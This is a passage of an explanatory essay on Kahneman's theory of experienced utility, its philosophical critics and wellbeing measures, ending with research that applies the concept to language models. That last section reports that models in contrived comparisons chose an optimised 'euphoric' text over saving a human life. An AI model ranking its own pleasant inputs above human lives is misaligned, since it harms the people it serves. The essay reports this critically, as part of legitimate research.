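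Mitrouchev proposes adding a "Time Distance" condition, under which separability would apply only to episodes far enough apart not to influence each other. The theory doesn't need this condition if the analyst has ratings from the actual sequence. The condition would be useful to an analyst who wanted to combine John's usual ratings for football and beer, since each might feel different when one follows the other. Kahneman's reply therefore makes the theory harder to use, because ratings of separate activities aren't enough to predict the total for a new combination.

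### Should every moment count equally?

Kahneman and colleagues defended time neutrality by contrasting total utility with decisions. People make decisions at a particular time, when immediate outcomes carry more weight than distant ones. An analyst assessing total utility must know the whole profile, and the date of the evaluation is irrelevant. Discounting would also favour actions with immediate benefits and long-term harms, including many self-destructive habits.

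Mitrouchev objects that people may have personal reasons to give some moments more weight than others. For example, a man feels −2 when he gets up for work and 7 when he plays with his cat in the evening, and he cares much more about the evening. If he cares more because the evening feels better, the difference between −2 and 7 already reflects this, and extra weight would count it twice. The objection holds only if two moments can feel equally good and he still wants one to count for more.

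For such cases, Mitrouchev cites the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man with "future-Tuesday-indifference". This man cares about future pain in the ordinary way, except that he does not care about any pain he will feel on a Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation on Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational because the day of the week is no reason to prefer the greater pain. Mitrouchev accepts that this supports Kahneman's position, but questions whether a person always needs a reason for such a preference.

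Parfit's example shows only that a moment's date is a poor reason to give it a different weight. Kahneman and Riis made the broader claim that a moment's contribution to the total depends on its utility and not on its content. They accepted that graduating from college is important because people look forward to it, remember it and live differently afterwards. This affects how other moments feel, but they held that in the total, the moment of graduation is "just another moment". Someone could reject this claim and still agree that a moment's date shouldn't affect its weight.

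### Lives that improve and lives that decline

The philosopher David Velleman rejects adding moments into a total in *Well-Being and Time* (1991). He compares a life that begins with deprivation and ends in success and a peaceful retirement with one that begins blissfully and ends in misery. He stipulates that each moment in one life matches a moment of equal wellbeing in the other. He thinks most people would still consider the improving life better. Dorsey calls this the "shape of a life hypothesis" in *The Significance of a Life's Shape* (2015) and finds it plausible. Kahneman's distinction between events and feelings doesn't answer this objection, because the two lives contain equal feelings in a different order.

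Kahneman and Riis considered a similar case and had the opposite intuition. They imagined a 60-year-old woman about whom we know only that her thirties and forties differed greatly in happiness. They saw no compelling reason to judge her life differently depending on which decade was happier.

The two intuitions are easier to reconcile than they seem, because Velleman doesn't think timing alone matters much either. He suspects that a politician who knew nothing else about his life would be indifferent between ten successful years in his thirties and ten in his fifties. The politician would care if he learned that the later success completed a slow rise, while the earlier one came before a sudden fall. According to Velleman, later events change the meaning of earlier ones. An election victory after years of toil shows that the toil was worthwhile, whereas a lottery win that lets the politician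 retire makes it unnecessary, even if both improve how he feels by the same amount. Ten bad years of marriage may be wasted if they end in divorce and a happy second marriage, but the foundation of later happiness if the first marriage recovers.

Kahneman and Riis described the woman's life without any of these connections, so their example doesn't test whether stories matter, though it is good evidence that dates don't. Velleman's examples are also limited, because readers may not imagine the moments as equal. A couple who saved their marriage would probably take pleasure in that, and the pleasure belongs in the profile. Velleman anticipates this objection and replies that people would explain their preference by saying that it is better for a life to improve. They might well say this, but it wouldn't show that they had imagined the moments as equal.

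Hersch and Weltman, in *A new well-being atomism*, defend the view that the value of a life depends solely on the value of its moments. Their account of momentary value is meant to include the relationships and narratives that critics say such views miss. Kahneman couldn't easily adopt this solution, because instant utility is how a moment feels at the time, and a year of struggle may feel the same whether or not it later leads to success.

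### What people learn only afterwards

A person may also discover something that changes their view of a past period. Alexandrova (2005), in *Subjective Well-Being and Kahneman's 'Objective Happiness'*, argues that ratings made at the time therefore can't contain all the relevant information. She is writing about subjective wellbeing, which includes both how people feel and how they judge their lives.

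In one of Alexandrova's examples, someone is elated at a rival's failure but later feels ashamed and decides that the elation wasn't real happiness. She expects Kahneman to reply that shame is unpleasant, so the re-evaluation does lower the total. She answers that this lowers the score only for the later moment, when the person feels ashamed, although they are also re-evaluating the earlier one. They now judge that they weren't happy then, and may want to erase the earlier pleasure from the record.

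Adding numbers to another of Alexandrova's examples, taken from the philosopher L. W. Sumner, makes the difference clearer. A woman lives happily with a partner who is secretly using her, and later finds out. Suppose she had five years at an instant utility of 4, followed by one year of distress at −5. The total is 20 − 5 = 15 units. Kahneman's reply accounts for the year of distress, but the five years still contribute 20 units, however she now regards them. Alexandrova argues that a method presented as respecting people's own judgements shouldn't rule out the woman revising her view of those years, though she doesn't insist that the woman must do so.

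Alexandrova accepts that nobody can change how a past moment felt. If total utility measures only the pleasure and pain in a period, the deceived woman's discovery shows that the sum can differ from her considered judgement of how well her life was going, not that the sum is wrong. The theory applies only to cases where pleasure and pain are the relevant standard, and the woman can reasonably deny that hers is one of them.

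Some of Alexandrova's examples involve values more than new information. A mountaineer may look back on a gruelling expedition and decide that it was as good as life gets, whatever the ratings from the climb would show. A man who values his family above gardening may want time with them to count for more, even if the two feel equally good and last as long. Mitrouchev's objection to time neutrality needed a case like this, in which someone has a reason for unequal weights that has nothing to do with when the moments occur.

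More is at stake when policymakers use the measure. Alexandrova imagines a woman who is content until she learns that her family and community have kept her from an education that other women like her received. Her anger will lower her later ratings, but no sum of her ratings can include her judgement that she was already worse off while she felt content. A planner who relied only on the sum would have found nothing wrong during those years.

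This doesn't make the cold-water students' choice a considered re-evaluation. They had learned nothing new about the pain since their hands were in the water, and they gave no sign of valuing the longer trial for another reason. Alexandrova agrees that a sum of moments may be the right measure for a painful medical procedure such as a colonoscopy, where reducing pain matters more than other concerns, but she thinks such simple cases may be rare. Other decisions, such as whether disabled people need more social workers, involve dignity and autonomy as well as feelings. For these, she suggests that an interviewer go through the record of total utility with each person and let them revise it in the light of their own values.

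## From objective happiness to the choice of a wellbeing target

Alexandrova's interviewer needs a record of a person's moments, but nobody can make a complete record of anything much longer than a colonoscopy. Kahneman and Riis cite a common estimate that a psychological moment lasts up to three seconds, which gives about 20,000 moments in a waking day and more than 500 million in a 70-year life. A researcher who wants to know how good someone's year was therefore has to sample moments from it.

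In 1999 Kahneman gave the name "objective happiness" to the average of a person's instant utility over a period. The word "objective" refers to the calculation. People give subjective reports of single moments, and a researcher combines them by a fixed rule, so nobody has to judge how happy the whole period was.

An average can mislead when periods differ in length. With the simplified figures for the cold-water trials, average pain is 8.5 in the short trial and about 7.8 in the long one, so comparing these averages would make the long trial seem better, as it did in the students' memories. Comparing equal periods avoids this problem, because the average and the total then always give the same ranking. If 30 painless seconds follow the short trial, its average over the full 90 seconds falls to about 5.7, which makes it better than the long trial.

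### Sampling the moments of a day

In experience sampling, a beeper prompts people at random times of the waking day to report their feelings. A woman who spends a quarter of her waking hours at her desk will be there for about a quarter of the prompts, so a plain average of her answers already weights each activity by the time it takes.

Experience sampling is demanding for participants, and in 2004 Kahneman, the economist Alan Krueger and three colleagues introduced an easier substitute, the day reconstruction method. People divide the previous day into episodes, write down when each began and ended, and rate their feelings in each from 0 to 6. Unlike experience sampling, this relies on memory, but only of specific and recent events. Kahneman and Riis report that in a study of 1,018 working women in Texas, the ratings reproduced the overall distribution and daily rhythm that experience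 sampling had found.

The Texan women's enjoyment averaged 4.68 when they were socialising with friends, 2.97 when commuting alone and 2.15 when doing nothing but dealing with their boss. Their income correlated at .05 with enjoyment over the day and at .20 with life satisfaction, a person's overall judgement of how their life is going. Life satisfaction and the day's feelings correlated at .38. One day is a small sample of a person's life, which would weaken that correlation even if the two measures had the same causes, but it would not explain why income is more closely related to life satisfaction than to enjoyment.

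Krueger and Kahneman also proposed a "U-index", which needs weaker assumptions about the ratings. Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues (2009), in *Rejoinder*, describe it as the fraction of time people spend in an unpleasant emotional state. Someone who is awake for 16 hours and feels bad for four of them scores 25%. The calculation uses only whether each moment is good or bad, so one person's 5 doesn't have to match another's, provided both can tell good moments from bad. However, the index ignores intensity, so two hours of agony in a day count for less than three hours of mild boredom. Krueger and colleagues said they had not meant it as a comprehensive measure of wellbeing.

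### Kahneman's change of mind

When he began this work, Kahneman regarded experience as the reality and life satisfaction as a biased judgement of it, as he told the economist Jan-Emmanuel De Neve in July 2022 in *A conversation with Daniel Kahneman*. He expected research based on experience to overturn what psychologists believed about wellbeing.

By 2005 Kahneman had given up part of that position. Contrary to his 1999 view, he and Riis wrote that life evaluations are "not simply flawed indicators" of objective happiness. Their reasons were that evaluations and memories play a large part in decisions, and that people care deeply about the story of their lives. They recommended measuring experience and evaluation separately, and left open what wellbeing is when the two differ.

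Kahneman and Riis thought some cases were clear. The French report much lower life satisfaction than Americans, by about half a standard deviation, roughly the gap between employed and unemployed people in the United States. Kahneman and Riis doubted that French lives felt that much worse. The French also describe themselves as less healthy than Americans do, yet they live three years longer. Across 18 rich Western countries, average self-reported health was uncorrelated with life expectancy (−.03) but very highly correlated with life satisfaction (.85). If the French merely give gloomier answers to survey questions, experience is the better guide to who is better off. Within one country, however, Kahneman and Riis thought that dissatisfaction could matter more than feelings, because social movements arise when dissatisfied people agree on what is to blame.

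Kahneman went further in later interviews. In 2011 he told the writer Sam Harris that it was "not tenable" to hold that only experienced happiness matters (reproduced in The Dish's *The Story Of Happiness*, 2011). In 2018 he told Amir Mandel of the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz*, "People don't want to be happy the way I've defined the term", and said they cared much more about being satisfied with the story they tell about their lives. Frijters (2024) quotes the interview in *Happiness fast and slow?* and concludes that Kahneman ended up advocating "life as it is told".

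In 2022, Kahneman said he had given up on happiness "as the solution" but had not adopted life evaluation instead. He had found that his theory of wellbeing didn't correspond to what people wanted for themselves, could not see how to resolve this, and moved on to other things. That fits his answer to Jarden in *Interview with Daniel Kahneman*, where he firmly opposed any single census question on wellbeing because there are at least two kinds of wellbeing.

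### Does wanting satisfaction make it good?

Kahneman infers what a theory of wellbeing should count from what people want, but his earlier work had cast doubt on that inference. The amnesic patient is content with the toaster that shocks him, and the students in the cold-water experiment wanted the trial with more pain. The economist Paul Dolan raised this problem with Kahneman after the 2022 interview, saying that if people are bad at predicting how they will feel, their goals are a poor basis for choosing a measure. Dolan also doubted that people's wants are so uniform. Among a few hundred students at the London School of Economics, 60% chose life satisfaction over day-to-day happiness and 40% chose day-to-day happiness.

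Kahneman replied that he was thinking of long-term decisions and didn't know what it would mean to maximise experience over the long term. This explains why people aim for satisfaction, since a career or a marriage is easier to pursue than a good average experience across moments, but it doesn't show that they are better off for doing so.

Still, not every want is a mistake like the patient's. He would change his mind about the toaster if he could remember the shock. A doctor may want her training even though she knows it will bring years of bad nights. Her preference is much stronger evidence than his against using objective happiness as the wellbeing target, because more information about how she will feel would not change it.

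Unemployment is the hardest real case for objective happiness. Frijters cites a 2010 study, since replicated, in which Knabe and colleagues found that unemployed people felt as good over the day as employed people did. They were less happy in everything they did, but they spent less time on work, which people enjoy little. For example, if an employed man spends eight hours at work at a happiness level of 3 and eight free hours at 5, and an unemployed man spends all 16 hours at 4, both average 4. Yet unemployed people are often desperate for a job, and their life satisfaction is much lower. Frijters takes this as a sign that experienced utility doesn't drive major decisions. A defender of objective happiness could answer that the unemployed are wrong about what a job would do for their days, but would then have to say that losing a job does people no harm on average, which few would accept.

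Some economists would still measure welfare by preferences. Hausman (2010), in *Hedonism and Welfare Economics*, rejects the view that welfare is the sum of momentary pleasures, and argues that welfare economists do better to keep measuring preference satisfaction than to switch to happiness. Even if getting what one prefers isn't what makes something a benefit, preferences could be good, though fallible, evidence of what benefits people, because people usually know a lot about their own lives.

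Frijters admires Kahneman's willingness to change but sees serious problems with making life stories the target of policy. A pain happens at a particular time, but a story about the past keeps changing, and a government would have to decide which version counts, perhaps the one people tell at election time or some average. The government could also improve the stories without improving anything else. If only the story matters, propaganda that makes people think better of their lives is acceptable, unless it leads them into choices that spoil the story later. Objective happiness has a milder form of the same problem, since a comforting falsehood can also make moments feel better, but a government can't raise it by changing what people believe about how they felt last year.

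### What the target changes

How a doctor should end a colonoscopy depends on the choice of target. Removing the instrument as soon as the examination is over minimises the pain the patient feels, but a doctor who wants to minimise remembered pain can leave the tip in place a little longer. In the trial with 682 patients, those who had the longer procedure remembered it as slightly less unpleasant. Frijters describes the same choice for a dentist, who can give priority to the patient's experience in the chair or to the memory that will affect whether the patient comes back.

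The two aims conflict less if the outcome includes what happens after the procedure. The trial gave some, but not strong, evidence that the milder ending led more patients to return. If a later examination catches a cancer early, it may spare the patient months of suffering, and those months count in a total of moments just as the extra minute does. An analyst who counts only felt pain could then recommend the longer procedure because of what the memory leads patients to do, without giving the memory itself any value in the total.

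Governments that measure wellbeing have mostly chosen to measure how people evaluate their lives. British Treasury guidance uses the WELLBY, which The Unjournal's *Pivotal Questions Initiative* defines as a change of one point in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. Some researchers use momentary feelings instead. Frijters, one of the economists who proposed the WELLBY, knows of no official policy evaluation that includes a clear measure of momentary happiness.

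This choice gives up the natural zero that Kahneman claimed for feelings. The Happier Lives Institute's *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (2026) explains why the loss matters when a policy saves lives. A neutral point of 5, where people are neither satisfied nor dissatisfied, has a clear rationale, but it implies that every life below 5 is bad. A neutral point of 0 implies that no life can be bad, even one of constant agony. Suppose a treatment gives ten more years to someone whose satisfaction stays at 4. It adds 40 WELLBYs if the neutral point is 0 and subtracts 10 if it is 5. Any value in between avoids the extremes but is hard to justify.

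### The separate value judgement

The 1997 theory leaves the choice of target to a separate value judgement. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin wrote that the set of outcomes for which experienced utility is relevant is "certainly not empty", but they didn't explain how to make the judgement. In 2024, Read tried to explain how, and proposed two main tests.

The first test is whether the measure captures everything that makes a moment good or bad. Read doubted that the colonoscopy patients' pain ratings did this. Similarly, a guest who rates her happiness at a party may rate only the party and leave out her worry about a medical result due the next day.

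The other test is whether the episode is independent of the rest of the person's life. An episode passes only if it would add the same total utility to any life, without altering anything before or after it. Read could think of no example, and colonoscopies certainly fail. Extending the period to include an episode's after-effects helps, but some effects will fall outside it unless it covers the whole life. He concluded that there may be no suitable cases, or at least very few.

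That conclusion requires more than a comparison needs. An analyst can say which of two episodes is better if both affect the rest of life in much the same way, or if the difference is too small to reverse the result, even when neither leaves the rest of life untouched. The two cold-water trials come close to meeting this condition, since nothing important in a student's later life depended on which one he repeated. The two colonoscopies may not meet it, because one may make a patient more likely to return.

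Feelings might be the wrong basis for judging even an episode that passed both tests. Read gives the example of the Vincent van Gogh of legend, who struggled all his life without reward and might still have preferred that life to a happy and unremarkable one. He also mentions a profiteer whose pleasure comes at other people's expense. In both cases, we could measure pleasure and pain fully, and they might still not be what matters most.

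### Measuring "experienced utility" in language models

*AI Wellbeing* (Ren, Li, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026) applies the concept to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, although it is uncertain whether they can feel anything. The team, at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, took the term "experienced utility" from Kahneman and tried to measure the "functional wellbeing" of 56 models. Functional wellbeing means that a system behaves as though some things were good for it and others bad, whether or not it is conscious.

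Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, describes how the researchers placed transcripts of two conversations in a model's input, laid out as if the model had taken part in both, and asked, "Which one of these experiences made you more happy / less sad?" They used many such choices to estimate a mean utility μ and a standard deviation σ for each experience. The standard form of this kind of statistical model gives the probability of choosing A over B as Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A has a mean of 1, B has a mean of −1 and both have a standard deviation of 1, the AI model should pick A about 92% of the time.

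Choices between pairs determine only the differences between utilities. Adding 5 to every mean utility would not change any of the probabilities, so the researchers needed other evidence to locate a zero point between good and bad experiences. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* page lists conversations with positive personal reflection at +2.30, creative or intellectual work at +1.32 and tedious tasks at −0.33. Attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules scored lowest, at −1.63.

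The team checked these scores in several ways. They asked models to rate single experiences from 1 (very unhappy) to 7 (very happy), and across 42 models these ratings correlated with the scores from paired choices at .47 on average. They also gave models a command that ended the conversation. Models used it more in low-scoring conversations, though the link was much stronger in some models than in others. Kahneman and Riis suggested a similar question for people, whether they would like the present situation to end.

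In a further experiment, the researchers optimised inputs so that models would pick them in the forced choices, and called these inputs "euphorics". One was a text about warm sunlight, fresh bread and the laughter of friends. Others were images that look like noise to humans. The euphorics also raised self-ratings and made the models' replies more positive, which the researchers take as evidence that the measures have a common source. In contrived comparisons, models chose a euphoric text over saving a human life, which is a reason to be cautious about treating such choices as a guide to what is good, even for the model.

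In the 1997 terminology, a question about which past experience was happier measures remembered utility, not instant utility. The comparison with human memory is imperfect because the model has both transcripts in its context and doesn't have to rely on a few stored snapshots. But it still gives one overall judgment of a finished episode, and the question doesn't require it to add up the moments. The researchers came closer to a momentary measure when they trained a simple readout of the internal activity of 12 models. The readout predicted the paired choices with 82.9% accuracy, almost as well as the utilities fitted to those choices (84.6%), but because they trained it to match retrospective judgments, it doesn't provide an independent utility profile.

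Self-ratings taken during a conversation might provide one, but the evidence so far is discouraging. In *Don't Ask* (2026), researchers followed eight models through ten-turn conversations and compared their numerical ratings with readouts of their internal states. Both changed during the conversations, but they did not change together. Wellbeing was the only one of four concepts for which ratings and readouts had a consistent positive link, and the link was small. When the readout was one standard deviation higher, the rating was between 0.05 and 0.18 standard deviations higher.

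The Center for AI Safety also publishes an index that gives each model's share of interactions that are not confidently negative. It resembles the U-index in reverse, but it counts interactions instead of time, so a two-line exchange weighs as much as one that lasts for hours. This builds duration neglect, which Kahneman treated as an error of memory, into the measure. A model with nine short pleasant conversations and one very long bad one would score 90%.

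Williams accepts that the models' choices are orderly and that something inside the models tracks those choices, but argues that this doesn't distinguish felt pleasantness from preference, judgement or role-play. A system can be disposed to bring about some outcomes without having any state that works like pleasure. A model that has learned which requests are inappropriate might end those conversations for that reason, and also call them sad when asked. Asking a model which experience made it happier presupposes that it can be happy, and may prompt it to play a character who is.

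Experiments could test some of this. Williams suggests altering the internal activity that the readout picks out, while keeping the conversation the same, to see whether the model then ends it. Researchers could also give models a way to prolong good conversations, and test whether they act to change their own states, as a person takes a painkiller for a headache. Gilg and colleagues have shown that changing such activity in one model changes which tasks it chooses, although the same intervention had no effect in a larger model. Williams considers their result the best evidence yet that a model compares options on a common scale, but comparing options in this way does not amount to feeling pleasure. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) is more optimistic about the research, and proposes three tests for when a researcher may attribute a functional welfare state to a model. It focuses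 mainly on how such states affect a model's behaviour, which matters for safety even if the model feels nothing.

Ren and colleagues don't claim that the models feel anything. Their paper describes current systems as "not necessarily conscious", and the Center for AI Safety's *New Research on AI Wellbeing* calls the paper agnostic on the question. Applying Kahneman's term to the models would mean taking a position, because instant utility is how good or bad a moment feels. If a language model feels nothing, it has no instant utility to measure, however consistent its answers are.
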